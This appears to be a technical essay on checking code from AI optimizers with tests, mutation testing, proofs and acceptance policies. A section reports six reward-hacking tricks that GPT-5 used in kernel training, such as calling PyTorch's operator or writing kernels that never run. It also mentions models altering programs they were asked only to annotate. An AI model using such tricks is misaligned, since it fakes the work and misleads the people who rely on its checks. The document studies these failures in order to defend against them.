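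The machine model needs tests on real hardware. Monniaux and Boulmé regard this as the main priority for increasing trust in CompCert, ahead of removing axioms. Zhang and colleagues compare LARK's model with real GPUs, including on boundary cases such as zero and powers of two, and repeat the comparison whenever they change the model. Such tests still only sample the hardware's behavior. But every kernel uses the same model, so one round of testing covers thousands of candidates, and the tests don't depend on what an optimizer has tried.

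### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because that intention exists only in their heads or in informal documents. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts methods from software testing, including automatic sanity checks and a way to write tests for specifications.

Testers can also apply mutation testing to a specification by making a small change to it and checking whether the reference program satisfies the changed version too. Suppose the specification for ReLU says only that *f*(*x*) ≥ 0. Changing the 0 to *x* gives *f*(*x*) ≥ *x*, which ReLU also satisfies. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the original specification but violates the changed one, so the tester has found a missing requirement. If nobody needs it, the tester can leave it out.

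You can also test the specification by mutating the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did with random edits. If a harmful edit still passes the proof, the specification does not protect the behavior that the edit broke.

A tester can also try to prove something absurd. To confirm the hole in IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues combined its specification with that of a simple counter. They proved that the combined specification allowed the counter to reach any value after a single operation.

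Such errors seem common even in published work. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that property-based testing flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. Using the reference program as the specification avoids many such omissions, but it is still easy to leave a repeated request or an out-of-bounds write off the list of effects that must match.

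### Search pressure on a short list

A proof greatly reduces what people have to review. They check a specification, a machine model and some connecting code once, instead of searching a few hundred lines for errors in every new kernel. Nearly all the known errors in CompCert and the three distributed systems were in parts like these, which are small enough to test thoroughly.

Fonseca and colleagues explain why the proved parts did so well. A proved component fails only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the tools that hides the first. When the mistakes are accidental, such a match is unlikely.

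With an optimizer, a fault no longer matches a hole in the trusted base just by coincidence. The optimizer discards every faulty candidate whose proof fails, so any faulty candidate it keeps matches such a hole. If the hole lets a program do less work, selecting for speed favors programs that use it. The chance of a match then depends on how many candidates the optimizer tries and how well it understands the model, rather than on how careful the programmers are.

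Users find about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker used for CompCert, and Coq's developers record whether someone could trigger each one by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé consider an accidental false proof in CompCert highly unlikely, and they assume that CompCert's developers would not exploit a bug on purpose. That assumption is reasonable for a small group of researchers, but weaker for a system that writes thousands of proofs and gets a reward whenever the checker accepts one.

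These studies are limited evidence of how strong the pressure is, because none of them measured how often an optimizer rewarded for speed gets a wrong program proved. The bugs in CompCert and the distributed systems were accidents. Fonseca and colleagues' random edits show that a simple search can get past a real proof, but a person pointed the search at the right function, and the search did not select for faster code. GPT-5.6 Terra's faster exponential is closer to an optimizer's behavior, and the proof stopped it.

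An experiment could measure this by planting known errors, as Efroni did with exploits in programming tasks. For example, researchers could put the faulty KVX memory instruction back into the model and let an optimizer search for fast, provable programs. The share of runs that end with a loop reading past its array would show how often the search finds an error that careful developers had overlooked.

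## Combining the checks into one acceptance decision

Tests, fresh comparisons and proofs differ widely in how much work they take and which errors they miss. Anyone running an autonomous optimizer therefore has to decide which to use first and which result determines whether a candidate is accepted. They also need a rule for candidates that pass every test but that a prover can neither confirm nor refute.

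### The order of the checks

| Step | Who writes the check | What the optimizer sees | What happens to a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the relation and the workload | People who know the callers | The reference program, the relation and sample timing inputs | If it shows that the reference program is wrong, people correct it before the search |
| 2. Test the tests | A tester or a separate agent | The tests, but not the surviving mutants | Each harmful surviving mutant leads to a new test |
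| 3. Run the visible tests | The same tester | Everything, including failed inputs | The optimizer revises or drops the candidate |
| 4. Compare on fresh inputs | A tester writes the generator | The verdict and, after a failure, the input | It joins the visible tests, and the next candidate faces new inputs |
| 5. Prove what a prover can handle | People fix the theorem, and the optimizer writes the proof | The theorem and the prover's messages | It joins the visible tests |
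| 6. Decide about the rest | People choose a policy before the search | The policy | A mismatch in use restores the old program |

Hidden tests that a tool cannot regenerate, such as recorded customer requests, should return only pass or fail, because every result reveals some information about the tests.

Once the search starts, the fastest checks run first, so that the slower ones run on few candidates. A fast prover can run earlier. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) reports an average of 2.46 milliseconds per Alive2 check, which is less than many test suites take.

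The agent that writes the candidates should not write the checks, and some checks should stay hidden from it. When Ye and colleagues translated programs into Lean, the agents repairing a translation never saw some of the tests it had to pass. In their optimization study, Ye and colleagues also fixed the timing inputs before the search and hid them from the optimizer.

The second step rarely ends with a perfect score. Ye and colleagues' agents used mutation testing to improve their tests, but in a later audit the tests killed only 101 of 190 new mutants. These tests ran whole programs, so they could not catch a fault whose effect never reached the output.

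Later steps may show that an earlier one went wrong, so people must be able to go back and revise it. Ye and colleagues ran their translation tools as a fixed series of phases. This reproduced less of the original programs' behavior than a single agent did, because the agents could not revise early decisions when a later phase exposed something they had missed. If a counterexample shows that a generator was too narrow, the tester should widen it and retest every candidate accepted so far, since the current best may have the same fault.

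Every check must also examine the same file. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of LARK, cite a study in which models changed a program when asked only to annotate it for a prover. A script can catch such changes by recording a fingerprint of the candidate before the first check and releasing the file only if it still matches.

### A batch of 1,000 candidates

To see how the checks interact, suppose an optimizer produces 1,000 candidates, 200 of them wrong, and no test rejects a correct one. Two of the rates below come from studies of different tasks, and the other numbers are assumptions.

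In Dristi and Dwyer's study, the benchmarks' own tests missed 21.65% of the faulty rewrites. At that rate, 43 of the 200 wrong candidates would pass. A second check that is independent of the first and catches 90% of wrong candidates would leave 4. Alive2 accepted 38.2% of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs. At that proof rate, about 306 of the 800 correct candidates would remain.

| After | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
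|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Tests | 800 | 43 | 5.1% |
| Second check | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Proof | 306 | 0 | 0% |

A 0.5% error rate sounds safe, but the optimizer doesn't pick one of the 804 survivors at random. It picks the fastest. If speed had nothing to do with correctness, it would pick a wrong candidate in about one batch in 200. If the wrong candidates are the fastest because they skip work, it picks one in every batch where any survive. Each wrong candidate has a 2.165% chance of passing both checks, so the chance that at least one of the 200 does is

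1 − (1 − 0.02165)²⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

To bring this below 5%, the second check would have to catch about 99.9% of the wrong candidates that pass the tests.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks miss different mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 43 wrong candidates use a shortcut that neither check's inputs trigger, such as one that runs only on an untested array shape. The second check then leaves about 22 wrong candidates instead of 4.

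Requiring a proof removes the wrong candidates, as long as the theorem and the trusted base are sound. It also removes 494 correct candidates, which may include the fastest. If provability were unrelated to speed, the fastest proved candidate would on average rank between second and third in speed among the 800 correct ones (801/307 ≈ 2.6). The real loss of speed is probably larger, since a faster algorithm often needs a harder proof.

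Tests still save money when only a proof can approve a candidate, because they reduce the number of proof attempts. Suppose the prover tries candidates in order of speed and the wrong ones come first. After both checks, it fails on 4 wrong candidates and then needs an average of 2.6 attempts to prove a correct one, for a total of about 7 attempts. Without the second check, it needs about 46.

### What requiring a proof costs in practice

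The proof rate depends partly on the optimizer. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to simplify short sequences of LLVM instructions and rewarded it when Alive2 could prove a rewrite correct. The share of attempts that gave new, provably correct code rose from under 20% to 90%. The code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for the hand-written LLVM optimizer the model learned from. A 90% proof rate would keep 720 of the batch's 800 correct candidates, though short simplifications are much easier to prove than rewritten loops.

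An unchanged copy of a program is provably equivalent to the original, so a model rewarded only for proofs would learn to leave programs unchanged. Fang and colleagues also rewarded resemblance to the hand-written optimizer's output and, in the last stage of training, speed.

Requiring proof seems at first to have slowed programs much more in a study by Singh and colleagues. They trained a model to imitate Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer that delays a calculation until the program needs its result, and accepted only rewrites that Alive2 proved correct. The resulting programs took an average of 0.218 seconds to run, almost twice as long as Wyvern's 0.110.

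The model was probably cautious because it had learned to apply the optimization less often than Wyvern does. Singh and colleagues attribute the caution to the verification requirement, but their results make that doubtful. Only 19 programs failed the checks at first, 17 of them purely because of syntax errors, and the model fixed all 19 within two to nine rounds of feedback. Its training also did not include Alive2's verdicts.

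### Candidates with neither a proof nor a counterexample

In the batch, 498 candidates pass both checks but have no proof, and 4 of them are wrong. Rejecting them all is the simplest policy, but it would discard 494 correct candidates, because a failed proof doesn't show that a candidate is wrong. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) designed Alive2 to avoid false alarms, so a counterexample from it is a much better reason to reject a candidate than a timeout is. If a candidate times out, the tester can try a slower prover before rejecting it, such as the one that Liao and colleagues built with a language model and Lean.

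*Keeping the old code as a fallback* can preserve part of the speedup. Fang and colleagues note that a compiler can always return the original code when Alive2 times out or finds a mismatch, so nobody has to trust the model's output. The fallback can also apply to only some inputs. If a prover confirms a candidate only for arrays of up to eight numbers, a runtime check can use the candidate for those arrays and the old code for longer ones. This helps only if the proved cases make up much of the workload.

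A third policy is to *deploy the candidate behind a runtime comparison*. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (Kwon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for loops that a language model has rewritten to process several numbers at once. Its system, CoV, checks the syntax, compares checksums from sample runs and then tries Alive2. If Alive2 cannot prove or disprove equivalence, CoV adds checks that run alongside the program. On 151 benchmark loops, CoV extended the coverage of this optimization by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC.

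Comparing every result with the old code's can cancel the speedup. If the old code takes 10 milliseconds and the new code takes 5, running one after the other takes 15. Kwon and colleagues reduce this overhead by running the checks in parallel and in batches. Even then, a program must delay any action it cannot undo, such as a payment, until the check finishes.

Comparing only a random 1% of calls reduces the added time to an average of 0.1 milliseconds per call. But users then receive an average of 99 wrong answers before the system catches one. The candidate must also be unable to predict which calls the system will compare.

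### Asking a reviewer to decide

The remaining policy is to *ask a human or AI reviewer*. T-LLM Compiler (Fazel, Gamage and colleagues, 2026) combines an AI judge with CBMC, a tool that checks every possible run of a program up to a fixed number of loop iterations. Its reported false-acceptance rate is 33.8%.

If that figure is the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts, it would let through about 15 of the 43 that pass the batch's tests. Only 4 pass both checks, but the judge would still have about an 81% chance of accepting at least one of them, assuming its mistakes are independent. A judge with this error rate could help choose which candidates to investigate, but should not approve them.

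Evidence from bug-finding supports the same division of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system that sorts real warnings from false alarms in Android drivers. When a language model made the final decision, it usually dismissed more false alarms, but every model tested also dismissed confirmed bugs. The system therefore has the model write its assumptions as code that other tools can check, and leaves the decision to an ordinary program analyzer. An AI reviewer for an optimizer could likewise propose a missing step in a proof, or inputs that might make the candidate behave differently from the original, but its opinion that a candidate looks correct would not count toward acceptance.

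Human reviewers also miss faults, as with the Linux driver's deleted null check. They are more useful for questions that no prover can answer, such as whether any caller needs ReLU to preserve NaN. If the answer is no, they can relax the relation, and the prover can run again.

### The checks used to train GPT-5 on GPU kernels

An acceptance decision has a further effect when it serves as a training reward, because the model learns from whatever passes. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used one to train GPT-5 at the company Makora. Their grader compiled each kernel, compared its outputs with the reference program's to within 0.001, and timed it. A kernel that failed to compile or gave a wrong output earned nothing. A kernel that passed with speedup *s* over PyTorch's compiler earned

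1 / (1 + exp(0.8 − *s*)).

This gives 0.55 for matching the compiler's speed, 0.77 for doubling it, and almost exactly 1 for anything above tenfold. A shortcut that gives a 374-fold speedup would therefore score hardly more than a legitimate tenfold speedup, but a shortcut that doubles the speed would still score well.

Tehrani and colleagues found six ways in which the model collected rewards without doing the task:

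- It called PyTorch's own operator.
- It passed PyTorch's result through a kernel that only copied it.
- It used kernels that added zero or multiplied by one.
- It ran a kernel and ignored the result.
- It put its kernel in a branch that never ran.
- It wrote a kernel and never called it.

Tehrani and colleagues added two checks. The first starts where execution starts, follows the names that the code refers to, and gives zero reward if it reaches no custom kernel. Most of the six tricks can pass this check because they refer to a kernel. The second check uses GPT-5 itself as a judge, with a list of known tricks and a label for new ones. They give no error rate for the judge.

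All six tricks return correct outputs, so they would pass a proof of equivalence. They matter in training, where the model is supposed to learn to write kernels, but they do little harm to someone who only wants a faster program. The ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 is a more serious problem for that person because it returns wrong outputs for some inputs. It contains a kernel that runs, so it would pass the name check, and if the test inputs came from [0, 1), only the judge could reject it.

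After training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of problems in a single attempt, up from 43.7%. With three attempts, extra tools raised the rate from 83.7% to 91.3%. Two of these tools would be risky in a long search. One explains why the system flagged a kernel as a trick, which also shows an optimizer what the judge checks for. The other retrieves earlier accepted kernels and strongly favors the fastest, so a single undetected shortcut could become the starting point for most later attempts. When a check exposes a shortcut, the tester should remove the kernel that uses it, and any candidates derived from that kernel, from any such archive.

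### Choosing the checks for a task

The strictest policy suits *pure functions*, whose only effect is to return a value that depends on the input. A candidate is approved only if a proof shows that it returns the same value as the old function on every valid input. Rejecting candidates without such a proof is reasonable because the old function still works.

Numerical kernels should have to pass both a proof in exact arithmetic and fresh tests of rounding, overflow and special values in every configuration in use. Before requiring proofs, people should find out which operations the prover can handle. Zhang and colleagues note that ProofWright could prove equivalence only for kernels that process each number separately.

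For *programs with input and output*, it makes sense to prove the parts that only calculate, as Ye and colleagues did, and test the program as a whole. Some of those tests should come from a separate source, because the Lean translation of 7-Zip passed 93% of the tests that the agents had generated (541 of 579) but only 63% of the hidden ones. Running both versions to compare them at runtime could send an email or charge a customer twice, so the second version should receive recorded responses, and the system should compare its requests without carrying them out.

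For *new features*, most of the effort goes into creating a reference program. People can write examples and properties, have several agents build simple versions separately, and decide which version is right wherever the results differ. After that, the checks for one of the other three kinds of task apply. The approved version is also the fallback when no prover can show whether a candidate is correct, so people should keep it working after a faster version replaces it.
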